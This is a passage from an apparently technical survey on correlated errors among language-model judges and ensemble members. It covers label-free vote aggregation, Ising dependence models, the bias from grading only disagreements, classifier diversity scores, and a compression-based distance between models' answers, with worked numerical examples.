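With no labels at all, the only data are the votes. Suppose that three judges vote on yes/no items, half of which are truly "yes", and that they err equally often on both kinds. The same votes can arise in two very different ways:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges agree | 73% | 73% |
| Each judge is the lone dissenter | 9% | 9% |
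| Each judge is wrong | 10% | 20% |
| φ for every pair | 0 | 0.44 |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 13% |

More items would not help, because both accounts predict exactly the same distribution of votes. If a is the rate at which two judges agree and e is their common error rate, then

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)² + 4φe(1 − e)

The votes give a = 0.82, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, e and φ. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) assumes that errors are independent given the true answer, which here means φ = 0. Then e is either 10% or 90%, and if we also assume that judges are better than chance, it is 10%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) writes out the general case, including the correlation terms that the independence assumption leaves out.

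A fourth judge allows a partial check for correlated errors. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) estimates the judges' error rates separately from each of the four possible trios and treats conflicting estimates as a sign of correlation. But if all four judges are interchangeable and equally correlated, every trio gives the same wrong estimate, so the check misses the correlation.

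Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, replace independence with a weaker assumption. They ask one model several times whether an answer is correct, then fit one beta-binomial distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, with the same correlation in both. Fitting these distributions without labels generally takes at least five ratings per answer and requires assuming that the model accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

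The tests covered seven models with three prompts each on two sets of items, for 42 settings in total. On the balanced set, which had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, repeated ratings had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A version that assumed independence gave 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers that missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial version's intervals contained that value about 90% of the time on the balanced set.

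This success depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. If the model accepts an incorrect answer ten times out of ten, the record is the same as for a correct answer accepted ten times out of ten. Models that represent groups of related judges have a similar problem. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) notes that such a model is in general not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can fit the same votes.

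*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses agreement between models only to choose which questions people should check. On 134 of 1,500 questions about images, every model with a usable answer chose the same option, but the answer key gave a different one. The key could be wrong, or the models could have made the same mistake. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the questions were shuffled.

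### Modelling the dependence between votes

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proposed a way to combine votes that allows for dependence between judges. It uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose parts tend to align. With J = 1 for a "yes" vote and 0 for "no", the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer y, is proportional to

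exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes "yes", and it depends on y. The coupling Wⱼₖ sets how strongly two judges' votes go together. With the other votes fixed, a coupling of 0.57 means that the odds of a "yes" from one judge are 1.8 times as high when the other votes "yes".

If every coupling is zero, the judges are independent given the true answer. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the dependence affects the threshold and how the weights are estimated. If the couplings differ depending on which answer is true, the amount of agreement is evidence about the answer, and the best rule includes products of votes.

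Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when judges' votes are dependent, a method that assumes independence can be no better than guessing, even with unlimited judges. In an extreme example, the judges always vote unanimously on items whose true answer is "yes", half the time for "yes" and half the time for "no". On "no" items, each judge votes independently at random. Each judge says "yes" half the time on both kinds of item, so a single vote carries no information about the true answer. If the two kinds are equally common, the independence method is wrong on 50% of items. A method that models the dependence answers "yes" when the judges are unanimous and "no" otherwise, and with ten judges it is wrong on only 0.1%.

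A second theorem covers judges that are individually better than chance. Suppose that on "no" items, 75% of a very large panel votes "no". On four fifths of "yes" items, 95% of the panel votes "yes", but on the other fifth a shared mistake makes 95% vote "no". The independence method treats those large "no" majorities as overwhelming evidence for "no" and gets that fifth wrong. The better rule is to answer "yes" whenever the majority is close to 95%, whichever way it voted.

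Both theorems compare methods for which the judges' behaviour under each true answer is already known. Unlabelled votes could reveal two kinds of items, one with near-unanimous panels and one without, but determining which kind has "yes" as its true answer takes some labels or another assumption.

For one pattern of votes in the paper's three-judge example, the independence method gives "yes" a probability of 97%, while the correct probability is 4%. But this pattern occurs on only about 0.25% of items. Over all items, the paper's probabilities imply error rates of 16.2% with the independence method and 13.8% with the correct model.

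The experiments used ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The methods learned from the votes on 1,000 to 3,000 items, without labels, and reached these accuracies:

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
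|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The gains over weighted voting are 6 to 10 percentage points, which is large for a change in how the same votes are combined. But Balasubramanian and colleagues hand-tuned the methods' settings for the best performance, which a team without labels could not do. The main comparison also omits the best single judge, which did about as well as the majority vote or better in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

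Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus had the strongest coupling on all three tasks, but models from the same family were not always more strongly coupled. On summaries, the two DeepSeek models had a slightly weaker coupling (0.098) than the average pair from different families (0.111). The couplings depend on true answers that the method infers, so a mistake shared by the whole panel may count as a correct answer. For this reason, they are not error correlations.

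### Updating estimates while a panel is in use

One way to try to learn from a panel's new votes without grading any is to treat the panel's own weighted vote as the true answer. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025) do this in *Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation*, giving a model more weight when it agrees with that vote. On the MMLU exam, their method was more accurate than polling every model and cost about 40% less.

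Estimating judges' accuracy from the panel's own vote can also favor judges that make the same mistakes. Suppose judges A and B always give the same answer on yes/no items and are right 70% of the time, while judge C is independently right 90% of the time. If all three start with equal weights, A and B outvote C whenever C disagrees with them. Measured against the panel's vote, A and B appear 100% accurate and C 66%, although C is the most accurate.

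Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study repeated checks of a single label. Their method keeps track of two explanations for a run of approvals, namely that the label is correct and that all the reviewers share a bias in its favour. Suppose that 80% of labels are correct and reviewers approve 90% of those. Reviewers also approve 90% of the wrong labels that fit their bias, which make up half of all wrong labels, and 30% of the others. The probability that a label is correct then develops as follows:

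| Approvals in a row | Assuming independence | Allowing for shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 88.9% |

Further approvals cannot raise the right-hand column above 88.9%, because reviewers approve correct labels and labels that fit the bias equally often. A new label helps only if its source behaves differently in those two cases. In simulations with persistent bias, tracking correctness and bias jointly rather than separately reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by 4.65% on average. Joint tracking requires known approval rates, and estimating them usually takes labelled data.

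Estimates also go out of date when a provider changes a model. One remedy is to multiply the old counts by a discount factor before adding new outcomes. After 100 graded items, the Dirichlet example in the previous section had counts of 6, 16, 18 and 80 for both wrong, only the first wrong, only the second wrong and neither wrong. Suppose that one model is then updated and the next 50 items give 8, 4, 5 and 33:

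| Weight on the old counts | Estimated φ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.38 |
| 0% | 0.52 |

The old estimate predicted two or three joint errors in 50 items, but there were eight, which is a reason to give the old record a low weight. Still, 50 items alone give a very imprecise phi, so it makes sense to keep some of that record. Replacing one model in a panel of nine affects only 8 of the 36 pairs, and the counts for the other 28 can stay as they are. If a provider may change a model without notice, multiplying the counts by 0.99 before each new item limits the total to about 100 items' worth of evidence.

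*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar precaution for systems that choose which verifier to call next. Its controller learns from a labelled calibration set how much each verifier adds to the others. If verdict frequencies, disagreement or failure rates later move too far from the calibration data, the controller stops using what it learned and returns to a fixed rule. This check uses only verdicts, so it would miss a change from independent to shared errors that left the votes the same, as in the earlier table. Detecting such a change requires newly graded items.

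### Grading only the disagreements

When two judges disagree on a yes/no item, one of them must be wrong, so teams often send only disagreements to a human grader. This hides every joint error. In the running example of 1,000 items, the models disagree on 200 and agree on 800:

| | All items graded | Disagreements graded, agreements assumed right | Disagreements and 80 random agreements graded, then reweighted |
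|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Only the first wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the second wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither wrong | 700 | 800 | 70 × 10 = 700 |
| φ | 0.375 | −0.11 | 0.375 |

Grading only the disagreements makes a substantial positive correlation look slightly negative. Also grading a random tenth of the agreements, and counting each of those items ten times, corrects this. The last column shows the expected result, but a real sample would vary, with an approximate 95% interval for phi of 0.19 to 0.47. Splitting the same 280 grades into 200 agreements and 80 disagreements would narrow the interval to about 0.28 to 0.44. Shifting grades toward agreements helps here because the number of joint errors is the main unknown.

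When there are more than two possible answers, models can disagree even when they are all wrong. Grading only the disagreements catches these joint errors but misses those where the models give the same wrong answer, which are the errors that a vote or a second check is most likely to let through.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, applies the correction. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude, assessed 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One author graded all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements, then weighted the two groups by how common they were. DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. If each verdict is either right or wrong, these figures imply that both judges contradicted the human on about 5% of responses, and that the phi between their errors was about 0.50. These joint errors are all among the agreements,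 so grading only the disagreements would have missed them.

Checking a small sample of the agreements provides only weak evidence that they are correct. For *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a security benchmark, experts settled all 107 disagreements between two rounds of language-model labelling and reviewed 90 of the 1,400 agreements. They changed two labels, but none among the 40 sampled tasks labelled free of inconsistencies. With 0 errors in 40, the true error rate could still be almost 9%, and the paper is right not to present its result as an upper bound.

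The weights must match how the sample was chosen. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), the judge's own predictions partly determined which responses people graded, and the paper warns that the unweighted counts do not give error rates for all responses. Human graders also make mistakes. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), correcting for these mistakes requires knowing the human error rates and assuming that the person and the judge err independently given the true answer. That assumption fails if both find the same items hard.

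### Assuming high correlation until data show otherwise

Some proposals from 2026 start from the cautious assumption that extra judges are redundant. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a panel of models to approve changes to computer infrastructure. It assumes a high correlation, up to 1.0, between the errors of models from the same family unless calibration data give a better estimate. At 1.0, five such models count as one vote. If later data changed the estimate to 0.4, they would count as 1.9 votes.

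Hu and colleagues apply similar caution to every verifier, whatever its family. They estimate how much information a further call would add, subtract a multiple of the standard error and treat any negative result as zero. The controller therefore gives no value to a verifier with little calibration data until the data show that it adds something. Unlike the family rule, this method also guards against errors shared by models from different companies, which can be numerous, as they were in Kohli's panel.

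## Diversity scores in classifier ensembles: whether they predict the gain from voting

An ensemble is a group of models that vote or pool their outputs. A diversity score summarises how differently the members behave, and many researchers have hoped to use one to choose members that will vote well together. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested this by comparing ten such scores with the accuracy ensembles gained from majority voting.

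Three of the scores are easy to calculate for the running example, in which two models are both wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, each is wrong alone on another 100, and neither is wrong on 700:

| Score | Calculation | Value | Sign of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (100 + 100) / 1,000 | 0.20 | High |
| Double fault | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 | Low |
| Q | (700 × 100 − 100 × 100) / (700 × 100 + 100 × 100) | 0.75 | Low |

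Disagreement is the share of items on which exactly one model is wrong, and double fault is another name for the joint error rate. Q ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when errors are independent. It is the odds ratio on a different scale. The odds ratio here is 7, so Q is (7 − 1) / (7 + 1) = 0.75. For larger ensembles, Kuncheva and Whitaker averaged each score over all pairs of models.

Their fourth pairwise score was phi, and the other six describe the ensemble as a whole. Some of the ten are closely related, and one is just disagreement multiplied by a constant. Another, called difficulty, is the variance across items in the share of members that are right, much like the variance of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

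### Ten scores and four experiments

In three of the four experiments, Kuncheva and Whitaker correlated the scores with the majority's gain over the best single member. The table ignores the signs of these rank correlations:

| Ensembles | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Simulated: equal accuracy, all pairs equally dependent | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All 563 possible results for three members that are each right on 18 of 30 items | 0.51 to 0.74 |
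| 14,700 trios of real classifiers for breast cancer data | 0.17 to 0.38 |

The scores predict the gain from voting well in the simulation, where only the overall level of dependence varies. In the 563 enumerated results, the members are still equally accurate, but some pairs can be much more dependent than others, and the scores correlate less strongly with the gain. In one of these results, the three pairwise phis are 0.44, −0.25 and −0.39. Their average is slightly negative, which suggests a diverse ensemble, but the majority vote is right on 17 items and each member is right on 18.

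For the breast cancer data, each trio divided ten tumour measurements among its members, and accuracy could vary as well. Kuncheva and Whitaker judged the resulting correlations too low to be useful for prediction. The correlation for double fault (0.18) had the wrong sign. Trios with more joint errors gained slightly more from voting, possibly because their members were weaker and had more room for improvement. Kuncheva and Whitaker also note that all the gains were small, which makes them hard to predict.

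The diversity scores correlated much more strongly with one another than with the gain from voting. In the breast cancer experiment, phi had a correlation of 0.98 with Q and −0.97 with disagreement. Double fault correlated somewhat less strongly with the other scores, at −0.56 with disagreement.

The fourth experiment compared the diversity scores with the accuracy of nine-classifier ensembles on two other datasets. The average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the dataset and the type of classifier. Double fault was an exception in one setting, where its correlation with the majority vote's accuracy was −0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva had also found that double fault and difficulty were the only scores reasonably correlated with the accuracy of a majority vote, which did not surprise them because both scores are indirectly tied to accuracy.

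Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that building diverse ensembles was sensible but that nobody had worked out how to measure diversity usefully. They recommended Q, mainly because it is easy to calculate and interpret.

### How accuracy gets into the scores

Double fault measures how often two members are both wrong, so it falls when members simply become more accurate. If two models err independently, they are both wrong on 4% of items when each has a 20% error rate, and on 1% when each has a 10% error rate.

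Disagreement tends to rise when a weak model joins an ensemble. Two models that each err independently on 10% of items disagree on 18% of them. Replacing one with a model that errs on 40% raises disagreement to 42%, although the errors are still independent. A builder who picks the pair with the most disagreement would therefore choose the weaker model.

Rearranging the first section's formula for disagreement ties the two scores to accuracy:

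average error rate = double fault + ½ × disagreement

When the average error rate is fixed, double fault falls by half as much as disagreement rises, so the two scores carry the same information. A change in the average error rate must change at least one of them, whether or not the dependence between errors changes.

The two invented ensembles below have the same disagreement, but voting helps one and harms the other. All errors are independent:

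| | Three equal members | One strong, two weak |
|---|---|---|
| Members' error rates | 30%, 30%, 30% | 6%, 38%, 38% |
| Average disagreement | 42% | 42% |
| Average double fault | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| Q and phi for every pair | 0 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| Gain over the best member | +8.4 points | −11.3 points |

In the unequal ensemble, the weak members outvote the strong one on 13.6% of items where it is right and correct it on only 2.3%. None of the scores predicts this, and double fault is better in the ensemble that voting harms.

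The result also depends on how gain is defined. The unequal ensemble's majority vote is 10.1 points better than its *average* member, a larger improvement than in the equal ensemble. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured improvement over the average member as a proportion of the average error rate. This improvement closely followed the rate at which members gave different answers, divided by the average error rate, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. High disagreement did not guarantee a large improvement if the members also made many errors. The ensembles mostly consisted of models trained in the same way, for which the best member is usually not far ahead of the average. When models differ greatly in strength, a vote can easily beat the average member and still be worse than the best model alone.

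### An audit of language models

In a July 2026 audit, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim measured this confounding in language models. Kim, who did not co-write the 2025 study of correlated errors, used 30 models on 453 questions from MMLU-Pro, 22 on 400 from TruthfulQA, and 20 on 578 from MuSiQue, where answering requires combining facts from several passages. The correct option had always been A in the first TruthfulQA run, so Kim collected new answers in November with the options shuffled and replaced the original results.

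Kim evaluated every trio of models. In all of them, another member was right on at least one question that the best member got wrong. But the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 5% on TruthfulQA and 0.6% on MuSiQue. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the majority vote on the other half, these figures rose to 16%, 13% and 3%, partly because the chosen member was not always the best on the other half.

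The audit covers five scores. Besides disagreement and double fault, they are:

- strict diversity, the share of questions that the two models do not both get right
- error overlap, which is double fault divided by strict diversity
- focal diversity, which is high when few other members fail on the questions that a given member fails

Strict diversity turned out to be almost a copy of the average error rate, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

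To hold accuracy fixed, Kim ranked the trios by gain, by each score, by the best member's accuracy and by the members' average accuracy. Linear regression then removed from the gain and score ranks whatever the two accuracy ranks could predict, and Kim correlated what was left. The table gives the correlation with the gain before and after this adjustment. Bold marks adjusted values whose intervals exclude zero when Kim resamples the models:

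| Score | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.68 → **0.32** | −0.57 → 0.24 | −0.43 → 0.01 |
| Disagreement | −0.69 → **0.29** | −0.62 → 0.25 | −0.59 → −0.13 |
| Double fault | −0.48 → **−0.40** | −0.30 → **−0.52** | −0.18 → −0.18 |
| Error overlap | 0.52 → −0.21 | 0.54 → −0.18 | 0.52 → 0.16 |
| Focal diversity | −0.49 → 0.11 | −0.50 → 0.09 | −0.60 → **−0.34** |

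Before adjusting for accuracy, trios that disagree more gain less from voting, and trios with more overlapping errors gain more. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, both correlations change sign after the adjustment. On MuSiQue, where voting almost never helped, most of the adjusted correlations are too uncertain to interpret.

Two trios with the same best and average accuracy can still differ in how accurate their other two members are. When Kim adjusted for all three accuracies, the correlation for double fault weakened to −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, −0.20 on TruthfulQA and −0.07 on MuSiQue. The TruthfulQA correlation was indistinguishable from zero under other reasonable ways of reading the models' answers, which leaves a moderate association only on MMLU-Pro.

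Even this association is partly arithmetic. From the formula for a majority of three in the section on nine judges, it follows that

gain = best member's error rate − 3 × average double fault + 2 × all-wrong rate

so a lower double fault increases the gain unless the all-wrong rate falls enough to cancel it. The formula does not show that double fault helps to predict anything on new questions. Kim tested that separately, using half of the questions to predict each trio's gain on the other half. The three members' accuracies explained 51–65% of the variation, and adding any of the five scores made practically no difference.

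*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found similar confounding in image classifiers. Ensemble members differ more on unfamiliar images, and other researchers had credited this diversity with making ensembles better at signalling uncertainty. But single models are also less certain about unfamiliar images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the single models were equally uncertain, the difference in diversity almost disappeared.

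### Choosing among equally accurate members

Kim's trios mix models whose accuracies on MMLU-Pro range from 49% to 85%, so the audit does not show whether a diversity score can help choose among members that are about equally accurate. Kuncheva and Whitaker's simulation suggests that it can, at least when all pairs are similarly dependent.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) provides good evidence from real models. It paired ResNet-50 with other image classifiers whose accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection was also between 74% and 78%. The more the two models in a pair differed in which images they got right, the more accurate their combination was. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images and ALIGN, which learned from images paired with text, on 75.5%. Their combination was right on 83.4%.

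Each pair usually gave the more confident model's answer rather than taking a simple majority vote, which cannot improve on the better of two models. When the two models were trained differently, each also tended to be more confident on the images that it alone got right, so disagreement was not the only reason for the gain.

Lim and Durrant (2020) respond directly to Kuncheva and Whitaker in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*. They put the members' average accuracy and average phi into a slightly extended version of the beta model from the section on nine judges. On six real datasets, the model always predicted the majority's accuracy to within five percentage points, and usually much more closely. Q worked less well in the same model because it overstated the agreement between members. They trained each ensemble's members by one method with random variations,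 which keeps the members' accuracies similar. Their result shows that phi is informative when combined with accuracy, and does not contradict the finding that a diversity score alone predicts little.

When accuracies differ, the diversity score can also be corrected for them. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, studied pairs drawn from ten language models. Each model answered every question many times, so a weighted vote between two models could improve on both. Raw phi explained at most 9% of the variation in gain over the better model. Dividing phi by its maximum, as described in the first section, raised this to 67% on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam. The exact figures are uncertain because all the pairs come from the same ten models.

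Ali also shows why a gap in accuracy is so harmful. If one model is right on 80% of questions and the other on 70%, the better model is alone in being right on exactly ten more questions per hundred than the weaker one. Adding the weaker model therefore creates more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one, however diverse the pair is.

*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing from 23 language models for three difficult science benchmarks. When models were chosen for having different errors or different sets of correct answers, without regard to accuracy, their majority vote was usually less accurate than the best member. A weak model's set of correct answers differs from other models' sets partly because it contains fewer answers, so choosing by differences in correct answers tends to favour weak models. Groups from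 a single model family did best, though often this meant only a smaller loss of accuracy relative to the best member. Marjanović and colleagues suggest choosing models of similar accuracy in future work but did not test this.

Kim likewise recommends measuring accuracy first and comparing diversity only among models of similar ability. But Kim's five scores and the ten that Kuncheva and Whitaker compared all require graded answers from every member. Anyone with those answers can count how often each possible ensemble's majority vote is wrong, then test the chosen ensemble on new items. For 30 models, there are only 4,060 trios to check. A diversity score saves more work when it needs no grading, such as a distance between models' raw answers.

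## Distance between 38 language models' answers: what one measurement says about shared errors

Researchers can collect language models' answers to open-ended requests, such as a request for a pun or a title, without an answer key. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether a distance between two models' answers to such requests predicts how often the models give the same wrong answer on exams.

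### Measuring distance with a compressor

Tieman and Markou sent 100 prompts to each of 38 models 50 times and kept 189,925 answers. They measured the distance between two answers with a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. With C for the compressed length and xy for the two texts joined end to end, the normalised compression distance is

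NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to 900 bytes and the distance is (900 − 400) / 500 = 1. If the joined text compresses to 700 bytes, the distance is 0.6. The distance between two identical answers is close to zero.

This distance also depends on the answers' length and characters. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times and measured the distances between the shuffled texts. Shuffling keeps the length and characters but destroys the words. For each prompt, they used regression to predict the real distances of all 703 pairs of models from the distances between their shuffled answers. A pair's compression score is its real distance minus the prediction, averaged over the prompts. A positive score means the two models'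 answers are further apart than predicted from their length and characters.

The adjustment reverses the relationship between distance and shared errors. At equal accuracy, pairs with a larger unadjusted distance had slightly more wrong answers in common (rank correlation 0.10), as did pairs with a larger distance between their shuffled texts (0.15). Pairs with a higher adjusted score had slightly fewer (−0.15). Tieman and Markou suggest that length and characters reflect vocabulary and formatting habits unrelated to how models solve problems. They interpret the adjusted score as a sign of how differently two models produce their text, though they acknowledge that a compressor cannot reveal that process.

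### Shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks

The same models answered each exam question five times. The questions came from ten benchmark families, from school mathematics (GSM8K) to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Tieman and Markou compared every pair of models' answers to each question. They calculated the share of comparisons in which both models gave the same wrong answer, among those with at least one wrong answer.

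In the running example of 1,000 items, both models are wrong on 100 and exactly one is wrong on 200. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 of the 100, the share is 60/300, or 20%. The share expected by chance is

h × e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and h is how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. With 20% errors and h = 0.5, this is 5.6%. The chance-corrected score is then (0.20 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.056) = 0.15, on a scale where zero means no more matching errors than expected. The correction assumes that each model is equally likely to err on every question, so shared difficulty still raises the score.

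Tieman and Markou ranked pairs of models by compression score and by shared errors. They then removed the part of each ranking that could be predicted from the pair's average accuracy, gap in accuracy and semantic distance, and correlated what was left. Semantic distance measures how much the models' answers differ in meaning, according to an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. The mean correlation over the ten benchmarks was −0.216, with a 95% interval of −0.309 to −0.122. Pairs that were more distant by compression score therefore tended to have fewer wrong answers in common.

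The size of this result depends on which embedding model measures meaning. In the table, accuracy is held fixed throughout:

| | MiniLM | text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score, with semantic distance fixed | −0.216 | −0.128 | −0.106 |
| Semantic distance, with compression score fixed | +0.160 | +0.054 | +0.024 |
| Semantic distance alone | −0.019 | −0.093 | −0.106 |

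Once the compression score is held fixed, semantic distance predicts no reduction in shared errors with any of the three embedding models. But MiniLM, which produced the main result, processes only the first 256 tokens (word fragments) of an answer. The other two process nearly all of it, and with them semantic distance alone predicts shared errors nearly as well as the compression score alone (−0.148). The two measures also have a rank correlation of at least 0.79, so holding one fixed leaves little variation in the other to test. The evidence that compression captures something useful is therefore stronger than the evidence that meaning is irrelevant.

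The correlation also depends on other analysis choices. Replacing the compressor with gzip, which is common but exploits less of a text's sequential structure, weakened the correlation from −0.216 to −0.070. With gzip and either of the stronger embedding models, it became slightly positive. Controlling for accuracy linearly instead of by rank, and leaving out semantic distance, gave a correlation of −0.077, with an interval that included zero. Tieman and Markou argue that ranks better suit the curved relation between accuracy and shared errors.

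The correlation was more robust in a version that removes each model's typical distance and typical level of shared errors. This version tests whether two models that are unusually far apart, given how far each is from the others, also share unusually few errors. In its strongest form, the correlation was −0.317, and it stayed between −0.305 and −0.338 under all three embedding models. A general trait of one model, such as a habit of writing long answers, cannot easily explain that result.

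### The same disagreement with three different correlations

As explained in the first section, knowing how often two models disagree is not enough to calculate phi. If both models have the same error rate e and disagree on a share d of yes/no items, then

φ = 1 − d / [2e(1 − e)]

A disagreement rate of 20% is therefore compatible with very different pairs:

| Error rate of each model | Both wrong | φ |
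|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | −0.11 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.375 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.58 |

Disagreement with the second model reveals all of the first model's errors in the first pair, but only a quarter in the last pair.

Grading a few items narrows the possible values of phi only slightly. If the true error rate is 20%, the average error rate of the two models on 50 graded items has a 95% interval of about 11% to 29%. With disagreement known to be 20%, phi could range from about −0.02 to 0.51.

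Answers to open-ended prompts are even less direct evidence about phi. They respond to different questions from those on the exam, and two models can word their answers differently without either making an error. How the distance between two models' answers relates to their shared errors has to be learned from other pairs of models.

### What the distance is worth in graded items

A correlation of −0.216 means that the compression score explains 0.216², or 4.7%, of the variance left in the ranks after the adjustments. To judge how useful that is, suppose the score also explained 4.7% of the variance in phi. This is only an illustration, because Tieman and Markou measured matching wrong answers, and the figures for phi below come from a different study.

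Among the nine judges in Kohli's panel, phi averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.111. Someone who knew nothing about a particular pair could guess 0.391 and would typically be off by about 0.111. If the compression score were also known, the typical error would fall to

0.111 × √(1 − 0.216²) ≈ 0.108

For a pair of models whose answers are one standard deviation more distant than average, the best guess for phi falls from 0.39 to 0.37. The 95% range is still about 0.15 to 0.58, so the second model could be anything from a useful check on the first to largely redundant.

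Grading about 110 items would give the same precision. With 20% errors and a phi near 0.375, the standard error is about 1.13/√n, which is 0.108 at that number of items. But knowing only the average and spread of phi across other pairs already gives a standard deviation of 0.111, equivalent to grading about 105 items, so the distance adds the equivalent of about five.

The same calculation for other correlations in the study gives:

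| Correlation with shared errors (sign ignored) | Remaining standard deviation of φ | Graded items the distance adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.106 (main score, Qwen3 embedding) | 0.110 | 1 |
| 0.216 (main result) | 0.108 | 5 |
| 0.317 (strongest version) | 0.105 | 12 |
| 0.452 (main score, best benchmark) | 0.099 | 27 |

The true relation may be stronger than these correlations. Each model answered every question only five times, and several benchmarks were too easy for the stronger models, which left few errors to compare. Random noise in the outcome moves a correlation towards zero. If half of the variation in shared errors were noise, the correlation with the true values would be about 0.31, and the distance would be as informative as about 11 graded items.

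Information about each model individually is much more useful than the distance between their answers. Differences between single models, mainly in accuracy, account for 61–85% of the rank variance in shared errors. Measuring a model's accuracy requires grading its answers, but not pairing them with another model's. After these individual differences were removed, but before any further controls, the strongest version of the distance had a correlation of −0.65 with the remaining variation in shared errors. That correlation is strong, but it applies to only 15–39% of the variance, so the distance accounts for very roughly 6–16% of the total.

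### Other tasks and newer models

The main correlation is an average over ten benchmarks, and the correlation varied widely between them. It was −0.452 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.340 on GPQA-Diamond, but only −0.043 on TruthfulQA and −0.031 on GSM8K. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models, the interval excluded zero on four of the ten benchmarks.

The published interval of −0.309 to −0.122 is for the average over benchmarks like these. Anyone using the distance on one new benchmark needs a wider interval that also allows for differences between benchmarks. The ten estimates give an interval of about −0.53 to 0.09, so the distance could be a fairly good guide on a new benchmark or no guide at all.

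Phi also changes with the task. The average for Kohli's nine judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.46 across tasks and prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.055. Combining that in quadrature with the remaining 0.108 gives about 0.12, so the 95% range for a pair's phi on a new task is about ±0.24. If a team checked the prediction with 100 graded items, sampling noise would widen the range for the observed phi to about ±0.33, which is too wide for a single check to confirm or refute the prediction.

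A compression score also depends on which other models are in the study. The regression that sets the zero point uses all 703 pairs, so adding or removing models can change a pair's score even if neither of its models has changed. How the models generate their answers may matter too. Tieman and Markou used one sampling policy throughout and analysed only the visible answers, not any separately recorded reasoning.

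Providers also withdraw models, and eight of the 38 were gone by the time Tieman and Markou ran a comparison with PhyloLM, a method that infers how models are related from the first characters of their output. PhyloLM's distance showed practically no association with shared errors when accuracy was held fixed, though the researchers could run it only through chat services, which do not suit it. On the 30 remaining models, the main compression score had a correlation of −0.112 with shared errors when PhyloLM's distance was held fixed, and the interval just included zero. A team that replaces one model in a pair has to measure the distance again, and it cannot assume that the relation with errors is the same for newer models.

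### Using the distance as a weak prior

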